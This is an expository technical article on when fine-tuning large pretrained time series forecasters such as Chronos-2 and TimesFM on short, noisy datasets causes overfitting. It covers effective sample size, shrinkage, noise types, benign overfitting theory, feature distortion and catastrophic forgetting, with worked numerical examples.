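# Overfitting When Fine-Tuning Large Pretrained Forecasters on Small, Noisy Datasets

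## Pretrained forecasters, fine-tuning and overfitting

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as daily sales, hourly electricity demand or monthly patient counts. Forecasting means estimating the values that come next. The older methods fit a new model to each series. ARIMA, for example, regresses each value on the values and errors before it, while exponential smoothing averages past values, giving older values less weight. Both have few parameters and remain standard baselines.

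A pretrained forecaster is a large neural network that its developers train on many time series from many fields. Users then apply it to series that were not in the training data. Researchers usually call such a network a time series foundation model. If its weights have not been trained on the target dataset, its output is a zero-shot forecast.

Users who have their own historical data can also continue training the network on it, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adapt the network to patterns that pretraining missed, but it can also make the forecasts worse through overfitting, in which the network fits chance patterns in the data that do not recur. Overfitting is more likely when the dataset is small and noisy.

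### The forecasting task

In a series $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the last known step, $T$, is the forecast origin, which Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) call the information cutoff in *t0*. The model reads a stretch of past values up to $T$, the context, and predicts the next $H$ values, the horizon. For example, a hospital planner who has four years of monthly counts through December and wants to forecast the coming year has a context of 48 and a horizon of 12. Some tasks add covariates, which are other series that may help the forecast, such as temperature or planned promotions.

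A single number per future month is rarely enough for planning, so most current models predict quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value the outcome should fall below nine times in ten. The 0.5 quantile, or median, usually serves as the point forecast.

Training requires examples with known answers, which can be taken from the history of the series. Each example, called a training window, consists of a context and the values that followed it. Sliding a window along a series of $n$ values, with context length $C$ and horizon $H$, gives $n - C - H + 1$ windows. For example, 50 monthly values with a context of 24 and a horizon of 12 give 15 windows. These provide much less evidence than 15 independent examples would, because they overlap. Each window shares 35 of its 36 values with the next, and even the first and last share 22.

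Many models extract several training examples from one pass over a series. *A Decoder-Only Foundation Model for Time-Series Forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google's TimesFM, which is trained to forecast steps 33 to 160 from the first 32 values, steps 65 to 192 from the first 64, and so on. This saves computation but adds no new observations.

### How a pretrained forecaster works

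Amazon's Chronos-2 (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) has a representative design. It first rescales the series by subtracting the mean of the context and dividing by the context's standard deviation, then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. It cuts the rescaled series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive time steps, and converts each patch into a vector. It adds empty patches for the future steps to be forecast. A transformer, a network whose attention layers let every patch draw on the others, processes the sequence. A final block turns the vectors at the empty positions into 21 quantiles for each future step, and the model reverses the rescaling.

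Other designs differ in how they represent values, produce forecasts or process the series. The first Chronos models assigned each value to one of a fixed set of intervals and treated the interval as a token, as a language model treats a word. Early TimesFM models forecast one block of steps, appended it to the context and forecast the next, so errors could accumulate. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) predicts the full horizon in one pass. *TiRex-2* (2026) replaces the transformer with a recurrent network, which updates a running memory as observations arrive.

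Patch length matters for short series. TimesFM-3 uses patches of 32 steps, so 24 months of history only partly fill one patch, as Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) point out in *Foundation or Formula?* A history of 50 months occupies two patches.

Pretraining data come from public archives, web traffic, company records and, increasingly, artificial series. Das and colleagues drew 20% of their training samples from artificial series. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, pretrained Mistral's models on artificial series alone and added real ones only in a shorter second stage. *Timestral* also describes the training data as defining a prior, a set of assumptions about which kinds of process are plausible. Given a series' history, the network approximates the forecast that would result from updating the prior on that history. Too much unpredictable variation in the prior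 makes forecasts too wide even for regular series, and too little makes the model overconfident. On this reading, fine-tuning changes the prior itself on the evidence of a single dataset.

The models range from one million parameters to more than eight billion. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, a review by Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), gives 1 to 36 million for TTM (Tiny Time Mixers), which replaces most attention with simple mixing layers. It gives 14 to 311 million for Salesforce's first Moirai models, 36 million for Moirai 2.0 and 120 million for Chronos-2. TimesFM grew from 200 million parameters in 2024 to 330 million in August 2026.

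Several other families appeared in 2026. The largest model, *Timer-S1* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), has 8.3 billion parameters, of which 0.75 billion are active for any one token. Datadog's *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) ranges from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. TiRex-2 has 38.4 million active parameters for single series and another 44.1 million for related series, and the two t0 models have 102 and 256 million. The newest family, Timestral (October 2026), has four sizes between 5 and 209 million. Its largest model ranked first on three public benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench, among the models its developers compared. Its 28-million-parameter version also beat the 2.5-billion-parameter Toto on all three, so size is a poor guide to accuracy.

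Fine-tuning studies lag behind these releases. When Laglil and colleagues chose models in April 2026, only two of the top five on GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 and a version of TTM, could be fine-tuned and had no test data in their pretraining. Much of the evidence on overfitting therefore concerns models that newer ones have overtaken at zero-shot forecasting.

### Fine-tuning and overfitting

In each fine-tuning step, the program draws a batch of training windows, has the model forecast them, measures the error and shifts the trainable weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Laglil and colleagues allowed up to 4,000 steps, with 32 examples per step for Chronos-2. If a dataset held only the fifteen windows counted above, 4,000 steps would use each one about 8,500 times.

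The main ways to adapt a model differ in what they allow to change:

- Full fine-tuning updates every weight.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small matrix product added to some of them.
- Linear probing trains only the output layer.
- In-context adaptation leaves all weights alone and supplies related series or examples as extra input at forecast time.

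Chronos-2 can use related series in this last way without extra training. In *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, Sen and Zhou (2025) gave TimesFM an additional round of pretraining so that it could use such examples.

To find out whether any of this helped, researchers divide the data into three parts. They update the model's weights on windows from the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as how long to train, and leave the test set untouched until the end, when it stands in for the future. With time series, the parts normally follow one another in time, because a random split would let the model train on values later than those it has to predict.

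Write $E_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ for the average error of a model with weights $\theta$ on its training windows, and $E_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ for its expected error on new data. The usual measure of overfitting is the gap

$$E_{\text{new}}(\theta) - E_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

As training continues, $E_{\text{train}}$ tends to fall. $E_{\text{new}}$ often falls too at first, while the model learns patterns that recur, then rises once further reductions in $E_{\text{train}}$ come from fitting noise.

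A fine-tuned forecaster can also be compared with the same model at its pretrained weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning has done harm if $E_{\text{new}}(\theta) > E_{\text{new}}(\theta_0)$. The gap between training error and error on new data is not enough to determine this. A fine-tuned model can fit its training windows far better than new data and still forecast better than it did zero-shot. It can also become less accurate than the zero-shot model within a few steps, if the first updates damage something useful it learned in pretraining.

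### Measuring forecast error

The most common score for point forecasts is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It divides the average forecast error by the average error of a very simple rule on the training data. The rule is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last observed cycle. With a cycle of $m$ steps,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}.$$

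Suppose eight quarterly values are 10, 14, 20, 12, 12, 15, 24 and 13, so $m = 4$. The absolute year-on-year changes are 2, 1, 4 and 1, with a mean of 2. A model forecasts 13 and 17 for the next two quarters, and the outcomes are 14 and 15. Its absolute errors are 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

A lower MASE is better, but a score below 1 does not prove that the model beat the seasonal naive forecast over the test period, because the denominator is calculated from past data and the test period may be easier or harder to forecast. In this example, the seasonal naive forecast for the same two quarters is 12 and 15, which gives it a mean absolute error of 1 and a MASE of 0.5.

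The MASE denominator is also unreliable on short series. With 24 monthly values, it is calculated from only twelve seasonal differences. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated one seasonal process 200 times at each of several lengths and found that the standard deviation of the denominator fell from 33% of its mean at 24 months to 9% at 200 months. For a second seasonal process, it stayed between 34% and 44% at every length. A MASE of 0.9 on one short series and 1.1 on another may therefore differ mainly because the denominators differ. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning on the same series is safer, because the denominator cancels in the ratio of the two scores.

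For quantile forecasts many studies use the mean weighted quantile loss, or MWQL. It starts from a lopsided penalty. If $\hat{q}$ is the forecast for quantile level $\alpha$ and $y$ the outcome, the loss is

$$\Lambda_\alpha(\hat{q}, y) = \left(\alpha - \mathbf{1}_{\{y<\hat{q}\}}\right)(y-\hat{q}),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the outcome fell below the forecast and 0 otherwise. At the 0.9 level, a forecast 10 units too low costs 9 and a forecast 10 units too high costs 1. This pushes the forecast up to a value that outcomes exceed only one time in ten. The MWQL adds the losses over the horizon, divides by the total size of the outcomes and averages over $K$ levels, typically 0.1 to 0.9:

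$$\text{MWQL} = \frac{2}{K\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|y_{T+h}\right|}\;\sum_{\alpha}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Lambda_\alpha\!\left(\hat{q}_{\alpha,h},\, y_{T+h}\right).$$

Here $\hat{q}_{\alpha,h}$ is the forecast for level $\alpha$ at step $h$ of the horizon. Lower is again better. Laglil and colleagues divide a model's MWQL by that of the seasonal naive forecast to average over datasets with different scales. Most current models train on the same quantile loss or something close to it, so fine-tuning directly targets this score on the training windows.

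### What counts as small and noisy

*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared pretrained forecasters with classical methods on 30 datasets. One of them, Hospital, contains monthly patient counts over 84 months, which the study averages into a single series. The first 60% of the series, 50 values, is the training set. Full fine-tuning of a model the size of Chronos-2 on that series would adjust 2.4 million weights for every observed value. The last 20%, about 17 months, is the test period. It has room for one 12-month forecast, so the final score on this dataset is calculated from twelve errors.

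A second case, from GIFT-Eval, is a dataset of readings from electrical transformers, with seven variables and 103 weekly values for each. The readings span about two years, which gives 69,680 time steps at 15-minute intervals, but averaging them for weekly forecasts leaves only a small dataset.

The number of series matters as well as their length. GIFT-Eval's version of Hospital has 767 series and 64,428 values in total, and a model can learn from all of them what hospital counts have in common. Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned on that version, so their Hospital result is based on a very different amount of data from Jerome and Simon's. There is no agreed cutoff for "small". Jerome and Simon suggest about 700 training values for a single series, but say they have not validated this cutoff.

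Noise is the variation that past values don't help predict. Jerome and Simon approximate it by dividing the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes by the standard deviation of the series. A smooth series scores near 0, and a series of independent random draws scores about 1.41, the square root of 2. Hospital scores 1.57, the highest of the 30 datasets, which implies that low months tend to follow high ones. The ratio is a rough guide, since a sharp and perfectly regular cycle also raises it. NN5-Daily, another of their datasets, scores 1.11 although most of its variation around the trend is seasonal. Hospital also has a moderately strong yearly cycle that a model could learn, but 50 months contain only four complete examples of it, each overlaid with noise.

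A zero-shot forecast already uses those 50 months as context. Fine-tuning uses the same values to change the model's weights, which helps only if those values contain something lasting that the model could not infer from context alone. Results so far are mixed. Laglil and colleagues found fine-tuning beneficial in general, though not for Chronos-2 on small datasets, and Jerome and Simon found that LoRA rarely helped. When does fine-tuning on such data beat zero-shot forecasting?

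## How much a short, noisy series can teach a model

Fine-tuning improves a forecast when learning lasting patterns helps the model more than fitting chance patterns hurts it. Whether it does depends on how many observations there are, how strongly they depend on one another and how noisy they are. Simple statistical models without neural networks show how these quantities combine.

### Counting the observations

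Ten years of monthly data contain 120 values. With a context of 36 months and a horizon of 12, they yield 120 − 36 − 12 + 1 = 73 training windows. But the first 36 values serve only as context, so the targets in these overlapping windows all come from the other 84 values, which cover just seven years.

Even separate values can repeat information, because neighbouring months tend to be alike. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones at hand. The standard example is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value's distance from the mean is $r$ times the previous one plus fresh noise. Values $j$ steps apart then have correlation $r^j$. If the series has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average of $n$ values is approximately

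$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} r^j\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

Independent values would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

A series of $n = 120$ values with lag-one autocorrelation $r = 0.7$ has an effective sample size of about 21. In *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, Gahtan and Bronstein (2025) calculate that 4,096 values are equivalent to about 2,731 independent ones at $r = 0.2$ and only 455 at $r = 0.8$.

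The formula requires a constant mean and variance, correlations that fade geometrically, and a series much longer than the span over which its values are correlated. A strong yearly cycle violates the condition on correlations. The formula also applies only to estimating the average. Dependence makes estimates of $r$ itself more precise, because the variance of the usual estimate is about $(1-r^2)/n$, which is smaller at $r = 0.7$ than at $r = 0$. A forecaster has to learn both the average level and how future values relate to past ones, so no single reduction in sample size applies to everything it learns.

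Gahtan and Bronstein trained small convolutional networks on simulated autoregressive series with an effective sample size of 2,000. The gap between test and training error averaged 0.074 when the autocorrelation $r$ was 0.2, but only 0.018 when it was 0.8. However, to reach the same effective sample size, they used about 18,000 values at $r = 0.8$ and 3,000 at $r = 0.2$. The extra values may explain much of the difference, and results varied widely between runs.

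Mathematical guarantees for dependent data use a stricter count, which includes only examples far enough apart in time to be nearly independent. With a context of 32 values and $r = 0.8$, Gahtan and Bronstein retain about 230 examples out of 18,000. Applying the same rule to the 73 monthly windows with $r = 0.7$ leaves one. Such guarantees are therefore practically useless for a single short series, though they are also very cautious (Gahtan and Bronstein's allow generalization gaps orders of magnitude larger than the ones they measured).

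### When a correction pays for itself

Suppose the pretrained forecast $f_0(x)$ is wrong in a partly systematic way, so that

$$y = f_0(x) + g(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g(x)$ is the systematic zero-shot error and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $s^2$. A simple stand-in for fine-tuning is a linear correction with $k$ parameters, which least squares estimates from $n$ independent examples. If the correction's inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, each estimated coefficient has a variance of about $s^2/n$, because it is in effect an average over $n$ noisy values. A new forecast combines $k$ such coefficients, so estimating them adds about

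$$\frac{s^2 k}{n}$$

to the expected squared error. The correction pays only if the systematic error it removes is larger than this.

With 40 examples, estimating eight parameters adds $0.20\,s^2$ to the expected squared error, and estimating one adds $0.025\,s^2$. Suppose the zero-shot forecasts are too low by $0.3\,s$ on average and otherwise as good as they can be. This bias contributes $0.09\,s^2$ to their squared error. Adding a fitted constant to every forecast removes the bias and introduces only $0.025\,s^2$ of estimation error, a net reduction of $0.065\,s^2$. An eight-parameter correction that includes the same constant also removes the bias, but its $0.20\,s^2$ of estimation error leaves the forecasts worse than before by $0.11\,s^2$.

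Training error does not reveal this. In the same model, the expected error after the eight-parameter correction is $s^2(1 - k/n) = 0.80\,s^2$ on the training examples and $s^2(1 + k/n) = 1.20\,s^2$ on new ones. The zero-shot error is $1.09\,s^2$ on both. Fine-tuning therefore cuts the training error by about a quarter but raises the error on new examples by a tenth. Estimating the eight parameters actually adds somewhat more than the $0.20\,s^2$ given by this formula, because new inputs differ from the training inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, the exact addition is $s^2k/(n-k-1)$, or $0.26\,s^2$ here.

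The right $n$ for a real series depends on how strongly the errors of the zero-shot forecasts depend on one another, rather than on the dependence between the raw values. A good one-month-ahead forecast already uses most of the dependence between months, so its errors may be almost uncorrelated. At a 12-month horizon, many of the same unexpected events affect the errors of both a forecast made in January for the following January and one made in February for the following February. For learning whether 12-month forecasts run too high or too low, the seven separate years are therefore a better guide to $n$ than the 73 windows.

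### Shrinking toward the pretrained forecast

There is no need to choose between applying the whole correction and applying none of it. Let $b$ be the true constant error in the zero-shot forecasts and $v = s^2/n$ the variance of its estimate. Applying only a fraction $w$ of the estimated correction leaves an expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

$$(1-w)^2 b^2 + w^2 v.$$

At $w = 0$ this is $b^2$, the zero-shot error, and at $w = 1$ it is $v$, the full cost of estimation. The minimum lies between them, at

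$$w^* = \frac{b^2}{b^2+v}, \qquad \text{with error } \frac{b^2 v}{b^2+v}.$$

That error is smaller than both $b^2$ and $v$. A small step away from the pretrained forecast removes systematic error in proportion to $w$ but adds variance only in proportion to $w^2$.

The same arithmetic applies to several parameters if one fraction scales them all. In the example above, the eight-parameter correction would replace a systematic error of $0.09\,s^2$ with a variance of $0.20\,s^2$. Applying only 31% of the correction reduces the error to $0.062\,s^2$, so it now helps. The single constant is still better, at $0.025\,s^2$. Shrinkage limits the damage from a correction that is too flexible, but a simple correction of the right form needs less shrinkage.

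The best fraction depends on the unknown $b$. Substituting the estimate for $b$ gives the correction too much weight, because the squared estimate equals $b^2 + v$ on average. If the zero-shot forecast has no systematic error, the square of a typical estimate is about $v$, which suggests applying half of a correction that is pure noise. Choosing the fraction on separate validation data avoids this bias but uses up part of the short history.

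Stopping training early or penalising distance from the pretrained weights has a similar effect in a neural network. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) describes the pretrained Chronos-2 as a general-purpose prior and LoRA as a restricted re-estimation with lower variance.

*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, by Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), extends the argument to linear models with more parameters than examples. Without a penalty, fine-tuning in their setting moves the pretrained weights the shortest distance that fits every target example exactly, noise included. They prove that a suitable penalty on that distance lowers the error on new target data. The best penalty in their analysis is proportional to $\tilde\sigma^2/(n\zeta)$, where $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\zeta$ measures how much the target task differs from pretraining. This is the same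 ratio, $v/b^2$, that determines $w^*$ above. If the penalty is weaker, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones reduces the error further.

Hao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the target task differs enough from pretraining for even unpenalised fine-tuning to beat the pretrained model, so users cannot use it to decide when to leave the model alone. The supporting experiments also use language models rather than forecasters. On a ten-point test of instruction following, Llama-3-8B scored 5.68 after ordinary fine-tuning, 5.78 with the distance penalty and 5.85 with both the penalty and weight averaging.

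### Four kinds of noise

The single number $s^2$ hides differences that matter in practice. So does a ratio like the one Jerome and Simon use to measure noise.

**Irreducible randomness** is variation that no forecast could anticipate, such as the exact number of accidents in a month. It sets a minimum forecast error and makes every estimate less certain, but does not bias forecasts. It affects quantile forecasts more than mean forecasts. With $n$ independent, normally distributed outcomes of variance $s^2$, the variance of the estimated mean is $s^2/n$. For the median it is about $1.57\,s^2/n$, and for the 0.9 quantile about $2.92\,s^2/n$, because few outcomes fall in the upper tail (only about four out of 40). A flexible network can also memorise its training windows. Each window has only one outcome, so forecasting exactly that outcome at every quantile level brings the quantile loss to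 zero. Memorisation therefore makes the predicted range too narrow.

**Measurement error** is the difference between the recorded value and the true one. In the outcomes, it acts like extra randomness, raising the squared loss and widening the quantiles. In the context, it also weakens the apparent link between past and future. For example, if an autoregressive series has $r = 0.7$ and is recorded with independent errors that have a quarter of its variance, the best coefficient on the last recorded value alone falls from 0.7 to 0.56. The lower coefficient is correct as long as the recording method stays the same, but a model fine-tuned on the noisy records will react too little after someone installs a better meter.

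**Outliers** are rare extreme values, caused for instance by a data-entry mistake or a one-day closure. Squared loss gives them great influence because an observation's effect on the fit grows with the size of its error. A single value $10\,s$ too high among 40 raises the estimated mean by $0.25\,s$. That adds $0.0625\,s^2$ to the squared error, two and a half times the squared error normally expected from estimating the mean. Quantile loss limits this influence. An extreme value counts only as one more observation above or below the forecast, however far away it is, so the median hardly moves.

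This protection covers only the outcomes. An outlier in the context distorts the rescaling that models such as Chronos-2 apply first. In a context of 36 values, one value ten standard deviations from the mean nearly doubles the measured standard deviation, which squeezes the other 35 into about half their usual range. Because the training windows overlap, a single bad value in the middle of the 120-month series appears in 48 of the 73 windows, as an outcome in 12 and as context in 36.

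**A change of regime** is a lasting change in the process, such as a new competitor or a new pricing system. Suppose the average level rises by $D$ and only the last 20 of 120 months come after the change. An average over all 120 months then falls short of the new level by $0.83\,D$, and with 1,000 older months it would fall short by $0.98\,D$. Adding older months reduces the variance of the average but moves it further from the new level. If the noise is independent, averaging only the last 20 months has a higher variance, $s^2/20$ instead of $s^2/120$, but is more accurate whenever $D$ exceeds about a quarter of $s$.

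Quantile loss doesn't protect against a regime change and can make forecasts worse. Squared loss leads to a forecast between the old and new levels, while the median stays close to the old level as long as most of the data come from before the change. The median is robust to outliers, and for the same reason the first months of a new regime have little effect on it. Pretrained forecasters rescale each context, so they can adjust to a new level once enough recent values are available, but rescaling can't correct for a change in the seasonal pattern or the response to price.

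When regimes recur, a long history can help only if it contains enough of them. If two regimes have a 1-in-60 chance of switching each month, each lasts five years on average, and the correlation between one month's regime and the next month's is about 0.97. For estimating how often each regime occurs, 120 months are then worth only two or three independent ones. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this kind of model, a Markov chain, to calculate effective sample sizes from the probabilities of switching. *Position* (2026), which argues against using one forecasting architecture for every field, gives a guarantee for series that change over time, but it assumes that the distribution eventually settles down. A future permanent change does not satisfy this assumption, and no amount of past data can reveal its effects.

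### Where parameter counting fails

The formula applies only when there are fewer parameters than examples, so it doesn't cover full fine-tuning of a 120-million-parameter model on 40 examples. Setting $k$ to the number of weights would give an added error of three million times $s^2$, but the actual error can be much smaller. When parameters outnumber examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the error depends on which of them training produces.

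Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse the same exact-fit solution as Hao and colleagues, the one closest to the pretrained weights. They derive exact formulas for independent Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions. Let $R_0$ be the systematic zero-shot error, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of target examples. Their formulas then imply that the error after fine-tuning, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

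$$R_{\text{tuned}} = \left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)R_0 + \frac{s^2\,n}{p-n-1}.$$

With 40 examples and 80 parameters, fine-tuning removes half of the systematic error and adds $1.03\,s^2$ of error from noise. With 400 parameters, it removes a tenth and adds $0.11\,s^2$. Both models fit the training noise perfectly, but the larger one spreads it over more directions, and its prediction for a new input depends only slightly on each, so the noise adds less error. The useful part of the correction is spread out in the same way, which is why the larger model also removes less of the systematic error.

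By the same formula, an exact fit beats zero-shot forecasting when $R_0$ exceeds $s^2p/(p-n-1)$. That threshold is $2.05\,s^2$ with 80 parameters and $1.11\,s^2$ with 400. Because it never falls below $s^2$, fitting the training data exactly helps in this model only if the systematic zero-shot error is larger than the noise variance. That condition is hard to meet on a noisy series, but stopping short of an exact fit relaxes it.

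Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so a better measure of complexity counts directions according to how strongly the data determine them. For a linear model with penalty $\lambda$, the effective number of parameters is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the inputs along direction $j$. A direction with large variance counts as almost one parameter and a direction with tiny variance as almost none. Take 1,000 parameters, with a variance of 1 in three directions and 0.0001 in the rest. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model has only about 3.7 effective parameters.

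Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, apply a similar measure to neural networks. They argue that it explains double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) adds that the effective number of parameters can differ between training and test examples, so a measure based only on the training data can be misleading.

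Researchers call overfitting benign when a model fits noisy data perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes this from tempered overfitting, which clearly hurts predictions but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins them. Hao and colleagues suggest why overfitting could be benign in pretraining but harmful in fine-tuning. Pretraining data are diverse and vary in far more directions than there are examples, so the model can spread the noise across many directions. A narrow target dataset, of which a single short series is an extreme case, varies in fewer directions, so the noise ends up in the ones that new forecasts depend on.

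The choice of loss can also matter. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a 2023 result that when small two-layer networks with one input fit noisy data exactly, overfitting was tempered under absolute loss and catastrophic under squared loss. Absolute loss is the quantile loss for the median, up to a constant factor, so this is mildly encouraging for forecasters that train on quantiles. However, these small networks are very different from transformers.

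Most of this theory assumes independent examples. Nakakita and Imaizumi (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Time Series Linear Models with Over-Parameterization*, show that overfitting can also be benign in time series. As the sample grows, the error shrinks at the same rate as with independent data if correlations fade quickly, but more slowly if they fade very slowly. Their proofs assume Gaussian data, and *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that such conclusions can change sharply for other distributions.

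Errors that shrink at the same rate can still differ greatly at any given sample size. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives this difference for unpenalized linear models with more parameters than examples. When the inputs are correlated over time but the noise isn't, the error from noise grows by a factor that depends on the correlations, about 2.9 for autoregressive inputs with $r = 0.7$. The increase disappears when the noise has the same correlations as the inputs. We therefore can't tell how harmful an exact fit will be from the series' autocorrelation alone.

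*Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) studies deep networks with more parameters than examples, trained by gradient descent on data whose dependence fades exponentially. The expected squared error shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-2q/(2q+d^*)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, $q$ measures the smoothness of the true relationship, and $d^*$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary. The number of parameters does not appear in the rate.

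The amount of data needed depends on how simple the contexts are. With $q = 2$ and a context of 36 months, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data if the contexts vary freely in all 36 dimensions, but less than three times as much if they differ only in, say, level and seasonal phase, so that $d^* = 2$. Kohler and colleagues' result explains how a huge network can learn from dependent data. But they start from random weights, assume a process that never changes and leave the constants in the bound unspecified, so their result can't be used to tell whether 120 months are enough to improve on a pretrained network.

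## What full fine-tuning does to a pretrained forecaster

We cannot determine from theory whether a short history is enough for fine-tuning, so the evidence has to come from training runs. Full fine-tuning is the least restricted kind of training because it can change every weight.

### One training run

From the loss on a random batch of training windows, the program calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved on its own. The optimiser then shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss:

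$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $\ell_i$ is the loss on window $i$, $B$ is the batch size, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Many studies use a variant called Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. A weight can then move by up to about $\eta$ per step even if the loss barely depends on that weight.

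With the settings Laglil and colleagues used for Chronos-2, 4,000 steps of 32 examples each, a run draws 128,000 examples whatever the size of the dataset. The weekly transformer data, for example, has 103 values for each of seven variables. The benchmark reserves the last 16 weeks for testing, which leaves 87. With a context of 32 weeks and a horizon of eight, each variable yields 87 − 32 − 8 + 1 = 48 windows, or 336 in all, so the run draws each window about 380 times. Because the horizons overlap, each outcome serves as a target about 2,700 times on average. The exact figures depend on how the software cuts its contexts. On the 15-minute version of the same data, 128,000 draws would cover only about a quarter of the available windows, even if none were repeated.

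Training on the same windows repeatedly makes the training loss a less reliable estimate of error on new data. The first time the model forecasts a window, its error is close to what it would be on new data, apart from the effect of overlap with earlier windows. By the second pass, the weights have already moved toward that window's outcome, including its noise, so the error is lower than it would be on new data.

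### Distorted features and overconfident quantiles

As well as memorising noise, a fully fine-tuned forecaster can get worse at predicting patterns that are absent from the new data, because different patterns share the same weights.

For example, suppose a pretrained network forecasts the change in demand as $a(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ is recent growth, $x_2$ marks a public holiday and all three weights equal 1. In the new series, the true effect of recent growth is 1.44. The holiday effect is still 1, but the training history contains no holidays. Gradient descent raises $a$ and $b_1$ together until both reach 1.2, which gives the correct product of 1.44. Forecasts for ordinary days are now correct, but the holiday effect has become $a b_2 = 1.2$, which is 20% too high. This error arises even without noise, and neither the training data nor a validation set without holidays can reveal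 it.

Researchers call this feature distortion. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026) recount in *Lost in the Non-Convex Loss Landscape* that Kumar and colleagues observed something similar in image recognition. When the pretrained features were good, full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing on images that differed greatly from the training images.

Fine-tuning can make other quantiles worse even if it improves the median. In the earlier example of an eight-parameter correction estimated from 40 examples, the expected squared error was $0.80\,s^2$ on the training examples and $1.20\,s^2$ on new ones. If the errors are normal and the model learns its spread from the training errors, it places the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles about $1.15\,s$ below and above the median. The range between them should contain 80% of outcomes, but it contains only about 70% of new ones.

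One result from Laglil and colleagues fits this pattern. On web and cloud computing data at long horizons, full fine-tuning of Chronos-2 lowered the median forecast's percentage error from 0.695 to 0.651 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, but raised the MWQL, on the same relative scale, from 0.393 to 0.435. This is only suggestive, because percentage errors give most weight to small values, and that alone can make the two scores disagree. A direct check would count how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile.

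### Forgetting in TimesFM

Training a network on one task can destroy its ability at another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Are Time Series Foundation Models Susceptible to Catastrophic Forgetting?* They fine-tuned TimesFM on one artificial series, then on a second, and measured its error on both after each stage.

Each series was a sum of sine waves with 2,688 half-hourly values, or eight weeks of data. D1 combined four waves and D2 three, with periods that were multiples of one another. D3 and D4 each combined ten waves with unrelated periods, so the full pattern never repeated within the series. The training set was the first 70% of each series, with a context of 256 steps and a horizon of 128. Five passes over the training windows at batch size 64 take about 120 updates if the window slides one step at a time.

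At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, those updates were enough to raise the mean absolute error on D1 from 0.15 after the first stage to 1.60 after the second, while the error on D2 fell from 1.27 to 0.08. The errors changed less on the harder pair, rising from 0.56 to 0.76 on D3 and falling from 0.90 to 0.47 on D4.

Karaouli and colleagues then repeated the experiment at lower learning rates, with these mean absolute errors for the first pair:

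| Learning rate | D1 after training on D1 | D1 after training on D2 | D2 after training on D1 | D2 after training on D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.15 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 0.08 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.053 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The fourth column deserves more attention than the study gives it. It gives the error on D2 after the model had trained only on D1, which shows how much of its general ability the model kept. Karaouli and colleagues do not report a zero-shot error, so the closest baseline is the run that changed the weights least, with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. Its error on D2 was 0.32, and the error at $10^{-4}$ was four times as high. At the higher rate, fine-tuning on one clean series had therefore made forecasts for a similar series much worse before the second stage began.

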